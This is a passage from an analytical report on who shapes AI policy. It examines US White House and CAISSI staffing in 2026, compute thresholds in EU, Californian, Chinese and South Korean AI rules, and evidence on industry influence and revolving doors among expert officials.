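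### Who made the decisions

Senior administration officials also competed for control of AI policy. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Several advisers who knew the technology industry were leaving. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had stepped back, and Sriram Krishnan, also from Silicon Valley, was about to leave.

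On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

| Person | Part in AI policy in 2026 | Education and career |
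|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Imposed the June export controls | Economics degree; ran a financial firm |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Received Amazon's warning and later pressed for Anthropic's models to return | Political science degree; hedge fund investor |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Helped reopen talks with Anthropic | Political strategist |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Helped order the halt to published evaluations | Law degree; Republican party official |
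| Michael Kratsios, White House science and technology director | Shares oversight of CAISSI | Politics degree; technology investor and manager |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Leads the Super Intelligence Force | Engineering and law degrees; corporate lawyer and financial regulator |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to run CAISSI; removed after four days | AI researcher |
| Chris Fall | Ran CAISSI for three months | Led a federal science office |
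| Arvind Raman | Acting head of CAISSI since July | Engineering professor and dean |

All three people chosen to run CAISSI had technical training, while most of those who outranked them did not. Clayton, like Xi Jinping, has an engineering degree but did not make a career of engineering. Clayton earned the degree in the 1980s and then worked in law and finance. A study that counted degrees would record Clayton's October appointment as an increase in technical training at the top of government, but that increase is unlikely to have much effect.

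The announcement of the task force gave technical staff no clear role. Trump said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consulting such a wide range of interests may help the public accept the results, but the list includes no independent AI researchers. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, was missing from the plan. Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, which may provide some scientific advice.

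A week after the announcement, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. According to the article, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. In November, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

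Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, because staff who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of being heard before a decision but may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results.

### Two councils of chief AI officers

The Biden administration created another group of AI officials in 2024, the Chief AI Officers Council, to coordinate how federal agencies use AI. In a Brookings Institution report, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) compared the 17 members they identified from the Biden years with nine under Trump. They found that 89% of the Trump-era members had held their previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. They concluded that the council was meant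 to bring in outside ideas under Biden and to put AI to use inside government under Trump.

The comparison is flawed because Denford and colleagues classified the Biden-era members by the last job they held before joining the council, but the Trump-era members by their current job. A computer scientist who left a university to become an agency's chief AI officer would count as coming from a university under the first rule and from government under the second. Council members run or advise on AI in federal agencies, so almost anyone classified by current job will appear to have a government background. The classification could therefore produce a large gap, like the one between 89% and 19%, even if the two groups had identical careers.

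Eight of nine is 89%, but no whole number out of 17 rounds to 19%. Three out of 16 does, which suggests that the researchers left one Biden-era member out of the calculation. The groups are also so small that moving one Trump-era member to the other category would change that council's figure by 11 percentage points.

The membership lists are also hard to compare. Each includes a secretary of state, Antony Blinken under Biden and Marco Rubio under Trump, alongside specialists in data and security. Jonathan Mayer is listed as a Trump-era member, although the Justice Department appointed him its chief AI officer in 2024, under Biden.

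Even with consistent rules, a member's last employer would be a poor indicator of technical training, because federal agencies and companies both employ lawyers and engineers. Denford and colleagues describe Trump's council as more concentrated in cybersecurity, data and information systems, and Biden's as a mixture that also included health, law and budgeting. If that description holds under a consistent classification, Trump's smaller council might have the higher share of technically trained members, even though his administration has put less emphasis on managing AI's risks. A better study would record each member's degrees and full career, and treat members who served under both presidents separately.

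The council's membership might matter little. The council coordinates agencies but does not directly carry out policy, and both presidents set its aims through executive orders and budget office memos. Trump's officials changed its purpose from managing risk to speeding up adoption, and members would have had to work towards the new goal whatever their background.

### Expertise without authority, or experts under elected control

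These events may show that expertise has little effect when experts have neither authority nor secure jobs. Burns's removal best supports this reading. Other AI researchers can infer from it that they could lose a federal post within days because of an earlier employer, and most people with recent experience of advanced models got it at a handful of companies. CAISI's staff in 2026 had neither the job security nor the discretion that makes expertise worthwhile in Gailmard and Patty's model. Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity programme that the White House launched in July, is another example. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the centre, the department's own AI testers, according to NDTV's *US AI safety agency head Chris Fall resigns after three months*.

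On the opposite reading, elected leaders were directing their experts, as they should in a democracy. Nobody voted for CAISSI's staff, and decisions about export controls involve weighing national security against trade and alliances. The end of the June controls fits this reading, because political leaders set the aim and specialists judged whether Anthropic had met it. Moving CAISSI's officials to the White House could fit too, if it means that leaders want to hear from them. Even Burns's removal might be defensible, because CAISSI tests Anthropic's models and the government could reasonably worry about a director who had just left the company. But his employment there was publicly known when the department chose him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic instead.

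The halt to published evaluations is harder to defend as democratic control. Voters and legislators can judge whether a president was right to overrule the experts only if they know what the experts found. The secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials directed their experts, by reading CAISSI's tests in June and deciding that other considerations mattered more, or ignored them by never looking at the tests. The public record shows that Fall received a briefing, but not whether he briefed the people who made the decision.

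The Office of Technology Assessment avoided part of this conflict. Its experts answered to legislators from both parties, and committees received their full reports, so neither party's leaders had sole control over what the experts studied or who could read the results. But the experts still depended on the legislators for their budget, and the office closed when a new majority no longer wanted to fund it.

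Some members of Congress now want to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule allowed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who favours a permanent centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A permanent centre would be harder for a president to abolish and might attract more staff, but companies and other agencies could still disregard its findings.

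The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further by authorising $100 million, moving the centre out of NIST and having it license independent organisations to audit AI models. The most advanced developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

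## What the text of AI rules shows about who drafted them

The wording of AI rules is another kind of evidence, because it records what the drafters chose to measure or forbid, and later events show how well those choices worked. Different mixes of politicians, lawyers and computer scientists drafted the AI rules adopted by the EU, California, China and South Korea. All except China's use a compute threshold, so the threshold is the easiest technical choice to compare.

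### What 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations measure

A floating-point operation is one basic calculation with two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, as JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it processes text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word):

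*operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

These figures are total numbers of operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed. Kutterer (2024) confuses the two in a footnote to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an otherwise careful legal analysis of the EU deal. A law with the same mistake would apply to fast computers instead of long training runs.

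Regulators like compute thresholds because they are easy to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points out that developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify the amount without seeing trade secrets. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and they also cost more, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU AI Act requires developers to notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

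### How the number entered EU law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. EU governments and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Many of its negotiators were not technologists. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, is a former judge. But the Commission's scientists had advised on the Act since 2020.

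Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that in November 2023 Spain, which was chairing the talks among governments, proposed stricter duties for "high-impact" models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy objected under pressure from their AI companies, and the Commission offered a weaker compromise. The 10²⁵ threshold appears in the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), dated 6 December, two days before the final political deal. Kutterer traces the deal to proposals from Spain and the Commission, but the Commission did not publish its own. The public record therefore does not show who chose 10²⁵ or what they knew about computing.

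Some computer scientists wanted a less technical trigger for the stricter duties, which does not fit the prediction that technical training leads people to prefer technical measures. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, proposed basing the duties on a model's impact on society, measured for example by how many people or applications used it. The AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly. Google (2023) also called compute thresholds unsuitable, but it opposed thresholds based on user numbers too, and wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Under the final deal, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also take its number of users into account.

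Detailed scientific work on the threshold came after legislators had chosen it. Erben and colleagues belonged to a group of 15 outside experts who advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025. They had to work out what "cumulative" computation included, for example when a developer uses one model to help train another.

The Commission also needed a lower threshold to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. It first suggested 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). After consulting experts and the public, it settled on 10²³, the figure in BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*. The higher figure exempted many small models. The change may be the clearest case of expert advice altering a number in the EU's rules, though companies also took part in the consultation.

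### Cheaper training and heavier computation at use

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take 10²⁵/3³, or about 4 × 10²³, three years later. A model could then match the ones the EU had in mind with less than a twentieth of the threshold computation.

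*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for four models. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama reported the figures for those models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the other two.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
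| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 but took only about three times as much computation, and by this estimate it falls below California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, although its developer reported results comparable to those of leading American models at the time.

The EU's threshold also has the opposite problem, because companies now spend much more on training. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that 10²⁵ would cover far more companies than the EU expected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) noted that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, while very few American ones had spent $100 million. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of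 models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

Whether the compute threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it as training runs grow. *The Closing Window* focuses on any model that could cause a catastrophe, so it calls for lower thresholds as training becomes more efficient. Technical knowledge helps in calculating a threshold for either purpose, but choosing between the purposes is a political decision.

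Computation done while a model is in use also weakens thresholds. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation on each question. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviews counts this extra computation. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

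Better-trained drafters could have avoided only part of this. Researchers already knew in 2023 that training was becoming more efficient. The EU's negotiators gave the Commission the power to change the threshold, so they evidently expected it to become outdated. But using a lot of computation to run a model, rather than to train it, became common only after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, nine months after the deal.

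Experts had more control over the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The independent chairs who led the drafting included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and legal scholars. Under the code's safety chapter, developers define levels of risk by what a model can do and decide in advance how they will respond at each level. This approach should stay useful longer than a fixed number, but it lets companies choose the levels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Comparing the code with the Act doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the Act had already settled which models the safety chapter would cover.

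### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a state senator and lawyer, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by a computer scientist. The final version of the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A model had to meet both tests, so the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computation became cheaper.

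Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He then sought advice from a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the mathematician Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge on the state's supreme court.

The group's draft report of March 2025 recommended more transparency from developers, independent assessments and a system for reporting harm. It also discussed using thresholds based on cost and other measures alongside compute. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, praised the draft but found technical gaps. The draft did not cover independent risk assessments before a model's release. It also did not say when developers should publish information, which matters because small updates can add up to a very different model. The group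 had missed these gaps despite its expertise, and learned of them through public comment.

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down. The emphasis on transparency follows the working group's advice, but the group had also supported independent assessments, and SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test, so the strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

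The experts therefore seem to have influenced the duties more than the threshold. Even that is uncertain, because Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign and fewer companies would oppose.

### A Chinese rule from idea to final text

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) finds that mid-level officials, academics, companies and journalists did most to shape China's early AI rules. Top leaders did not write the rules, so the return of engineers to the top leadership in 2022 reveals little about them. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, knows a great deal about controlling online content but has limited expertise of its own in the technical and legal details of AI. It may consult more than 100 outside experts on a single rule and sometimes asks them to draft parts of it.

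China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in apps, began with a dispute over news. In 2016 the founder of the company behind Toutiao, a popular news app, said the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's main newspaper attacked this idea because the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the stories the media promoted.

In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms. The alliance set up a committee led by a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with companies and academics and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee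 listed these algorithms as a subject for regulation.

The administration's legal bureau appears to have led the drafting. Other bureaus and ministries commented on the text before the administration published a draft in August 2021. The antitrust regulator probably added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. The final version came out in December.

One provision of the rule requires companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying food-delivery riders, and a magazine article in September 2020 used their research to show how delivery algorithms pushed riders into dangerous driving. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that it included the protections because of the public outcry that followed. A committee of engineers studying how to recommend news might never have considered delivery riders.

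The rule's main technical choice was a public registry of algorithms. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, another expert pointed to New York City's list of algorithms used by city agencies. Companies were unsure at first what to register, and in one meeting officials understood so little that ByteDance's staff had to explain algorithms with metaphors.

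The registry has nevertheless lasted. By 2023 regulators were using it almost as a licensing system for generative AI, refusing registrations until they considered the model safe enough. A draft technical standard that October set numerical tests, such as requiring acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts. The technical specialists produced more measurable rules than the lawyers had, although a standards body's job is to write measurable tests.

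### Who softened China's generative AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft on generative AI required output to be "true and accurate" and banned discriminatory content without defining it. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the ban "an impossibly tall technical demand". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, considered the accuracy requirement a potentially insurmountable obstacle for chatbots.

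Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the draft with the final version of July 2023:

| Subject | April draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from generating it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
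| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | No fines in the measures themselves |
| Building profiles of users from what they type | Banned | No ban |

Sun and Zeng link the changes to comments from legal experts, companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and research institutes connected to the industry ministry. Six other agencies joined the Cyberspace Administration in issuing the final version, and some of them are responsible for promoting industry.

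The first two changes corrected technical mistakes. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet and cannot guarantee that all of it is accurate. Technical difficulty does not explain the other two, because a company can easily pay a fine or refrain from profiling its users. Those who corrected the draft's errors included companies that benefited from weaker rules. If the Cyberspace Administration had employed more AI specialists, it might have fixed the errors itself and been better able to tell which complaints were genuine.

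Similar disputes followed. According to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an early version of a security standard required developers to blacklist certain sources of training data, but later versions dropped this requirement. In December 2025 the administration published draft rules for AI companions that again set demanding conditions for training data. Either its drafters had not learned from 2023, or they start with strict demands because they expect to bargain.

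### South Korea's AI researchers in office

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, so no single drafter's training can explain the text. The Act places safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold but leaves the government to set that threshold by decree.

Two AI researchers took senior posts in mid-2025. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had run the AI research institute at the electronics group LG, became science minister. Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at the internet company Naver, became the president's senior secretary for AI. Bae's ministry then prepared the decree, which took effect with the Act in January 2026. The decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure California already used, and added further conditions. The ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

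The timing suggests that the researchers made the law milder in practice, but there are other explanations. In April 2025, before either researcher took office, the legislator Hwang Jung-a had proposed suspending the Act's main duties for three years. That June, the country elected a president who had promised to make it one of the world's top three AI powers. Both researchers came from companies that the Act regulates, so they may have brought the industry's outlook as well as its knowledge.

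The previous science minister, Yoo Sang-im, was a professor of materials engineering. The ministry therefore had a technically trained leader before and after the change of minister, and gained AI expertise.

### Errors that trained drafters might avoid

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, explains why common ways of regulating AI can fail. It separates technical feasibility (whether the necessary methods exist) from institutional feasibility (whether an agency could run the system). Its analysis can serve as a checklist for the rules above.

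| Type of rule | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some information is impossible to collect | The agency needs experts to check it | China requires watermarks on all AI-generated content, but reliable watermarks for text may not exist |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many filings, evasion and poor coordination between agencies | Compute thresholds miss efficient models |
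| Licensing | One standard can hardly suit every use | Agencies struggle to supervise developers | China's registry became a licence in practice |
| Auditing | Auditors lack agreed tests | Auditors may not be independent | California dropped mandatory audits |

Drafters with AI expertise should catch many of the technical problems. For example, they would know that different definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are suitable in group A and 20 in group B. The tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are suitable, so its treatment of the groups is equal by these two measures. But it also selects 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group A (10 of 50) and only 5% of those in group B (4 of 80).

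In group A, the tool selects 40 suitable applicants and 10 unsuitable ones. In group B, it selects 16 suitable applicants and 4 unsuitable ones. An unsuitable applicant has a 20% chance of selection in group A (10 of 50) but only 5% in group B (4 of 80). When the groups have different shares of suitable applicants, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise the share of suitable applicants selected, the share of unsuitable applicants selected and the share of selected applicants who are suitable. A law that bans unequal error rates without specifying which rate it means would leave companies and courts to guess.

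A computer science degree helps less with institutional problems, such as working out how many filings an agency will receive, who will read them and who will pay the auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff shortly before its powers began. An experienced administrator may be more likely than an engineer to ask whether that is enough.

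Guha and colleagues also warn against regulating the wrong thing. If the aim is to prevent biological weapons, controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might work better than controls on language models. Drafters who know mainly about AI could easily overlook this option because it lies outside their field.

### Why a text cannot reveal what other drafters would have written

The four governments differ in many ways besides their drafters' training. The EU needed agreement among 27 countries, California's legislators faced a governor's veto, China's regulator answers to a ruling party that wants to control online content, and South Korea's new government wanted rapid growth in AI. Companies lobbied in all four places. A milder rule could reflect any of these influences, and nobody can know how the same negotiations would have gone with different drafters.

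The texts are also not independent of one another. The figure of 10²⁶ appeared in a US executive order in October 2023, before California and South Korea adopted it. Some of the same people advised several governments. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, co-wrote Guha and colleagues' essay, served as a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice and was a lead writer of the California working group's report. Cuéllar, who co-led that group, also co-wrote the essay. The EU's code and SB 53 both emphasise transparency, perhaps because they drew on the same small circle of people, which is how technocratic capture could begin.

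Successive drafts of one rule make a better comparison than rules from different countries, because the country and its political system stay the same. China's generative AI measures come closest to allowing this comparison, but the agencies in charge changed along with the text. Researchers with access to internal comments could identify which clauses changed because of technical advice, and whether the advice came from officials or from companies. They could then check whether those clauses later needed fewer corrections than the rest of the rule.

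## Evidence on industry influence over expert officials

The dispute over China's draft rules on generative AI is one reason for a regulator to employ AI specialists who can check what companies say. But many of these specialists learned their skills at the companies the regulator oversees. They often need those companies' permission to test unreleased models, and they may want to work for them again.

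A government that hires experts from industry to reduce its dependence on industry may bring the industry's outlook into government. If it turns them away, as the White House did with Collin Burns, it loses their expertise. Research on AI has mostly recorded how companies try to influence officials. Studies of patents and finance come closer to measuring whether officials' decisions change.

### Interviews and news reports

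*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, and none was with anyone working for a general-purpose AI developer. The researchers showed the experts a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

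Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, and nine covered information management, in which companies choose which facts to share. These counts measure what worried the experts, not how often companies changed a rule, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or never appear, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

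Several answers suggest that technical training is a limited defence against industry influence. One interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more of them and can produce more statistics. An official who is good at such arguments may let the company choose the subject and then lose on the facts. Another interviewee thought that technical staff in congressional offices made the most extreme regulation less likely. These staff may stop unworkable bills, or they may share the industry's dislike of strict ones.

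Experts in seven interviews worried about status, including the deference that officials show to technical experts from industry. An official with similar training might defer less. Nobody in the interviews said that regulators identified with the AI industry, as James Kwak argues financial regulators did with the finance industry. But the British and American testing bodies were only a few months old at the time and had hired few people from AI companies.

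Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 examples of them in 100 news articles. Ten involved the revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it oversees. Six of these were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while in office.

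The researchers took 25 articles from their own collection and 75 from a search of Reuters coverage. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on the choice of articles. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two people read each one, and before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

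The list is broad enough to include sponsoring conferences and breaking privacy law, which may be objectionable without changing any rule. Regulatory capture requires policy that goes against the public interest, and Birhane and colleagues did not test whether their examples led to such policy. They state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, but they also call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their examples alone cannot justify.

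### What companies submit to regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Companies could use this process for information capture by sending more technical material than officials can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, most of it from individuals. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664.

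The researchers checked a language model against comments they had labelled by hand, then used it to find the sources that each comment cited. They compared the groups, adjusting for comment length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment cited nearly ten. The table shows the number of sources each group cited as a multiple of the number businesses cited.

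| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The researchers conclude that businesses do not supply more technical information than others, but they measured this by counting citations. A company's description of its own unpublished test results would add nothing to the count unless it cited a source. The researchers also left out extra attachments, where a company might put its data. Information capture depends on facts that only the company has, which are the least likely to have a published source. The study is good evidence that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with references, but it provides little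 evidence about whether officials rely on companies for facts they cannot check.

Counting businesses and trade associations separately also makes industry's contribution look smaller. Companies often speak through their associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest that companies and associations may divide the work.

Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these citations. Those 38 included thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities, which contradicts a statement in the paper that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to work that had not passed peer review, compared with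 39% for universities. Technical training could help here, because an official who can't judge a paper's methods has little basis for assessing research that no journal has reviewed.

Nobody can yet say whether these comments affected AI rules, since many of the proposals have not led to any. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they mentioned a comment. Agencies may mention companies' comments mainly to protect a rule from legal challenge.

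None of this research compares officials with and without technical training. A researcher could record the backgrounds of the staff who handled each proposal and test whether trained officials follow companies' comments less closely.

### Careers after government

In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* reported on 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. This is some evidence against the idea that government AI jobs turn career civil servants into company executives.

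But a career that continues in the same direction can still involve a conflict of interest. A budget office spokesperson described Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as also being chief AI officer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). He then returned to Palantir, a major government software contractor (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). Travis Hoppe spent 15 years in federal service and became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* lists him as chief AI officer of GroundVue. Both men stayed in their field, but only Barbaccia went back to a former employer. These moves don't show how either man treated any company while in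 office.

Chief AI officers mostly oversee the government's own use of AI, so their conflicts of interest are more likely to concern contracts than safety rules. FedScoop reported that Stephen Ehikian left the second most senior job at the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to become chief executive of the software company C3 AI. Any conflicts of interest in his case would also be more likely to concern contracts than safety rules.

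The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, keeps a list of former Biden officials who now work in or for the AI industry, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), the group argues that companies use such hires to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The list can't test this claim because it doesn't show whether these officials made decisions more favorable to the industry than colleagues who went elsewhere. Companies also hire former officials for ordinary reasons, such as needing someone who understands the rules.

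### The dispute over outside experts in the Biden White House

Officials can also have ties to private donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy while Matheny held senior White House posts (March 2021 to June 2022). Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan led a project on AI and cybersecurity.

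Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. The objection concerns CSET's funding, which included $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

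In 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about such arrangements, arguing that there was reason to fear AI fellows were shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND, the research organisation that Matheny now runs, for his comment, but published none.

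The documents show a chain of connections, but no instruction from a donor. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. This selection effect can influence policy without any improper request. If one foundation pays for much of the training and research in a small field, a government that looks for experts there will find many who share the foundation's priorities. That would be closer to technocratic capture than to regulatory capture. Companies' interests also conflicted in this case, because the export limits cost American chipmakers sales.

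In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removed a personal financial interest, but government officials could still share the foundation's outlook.

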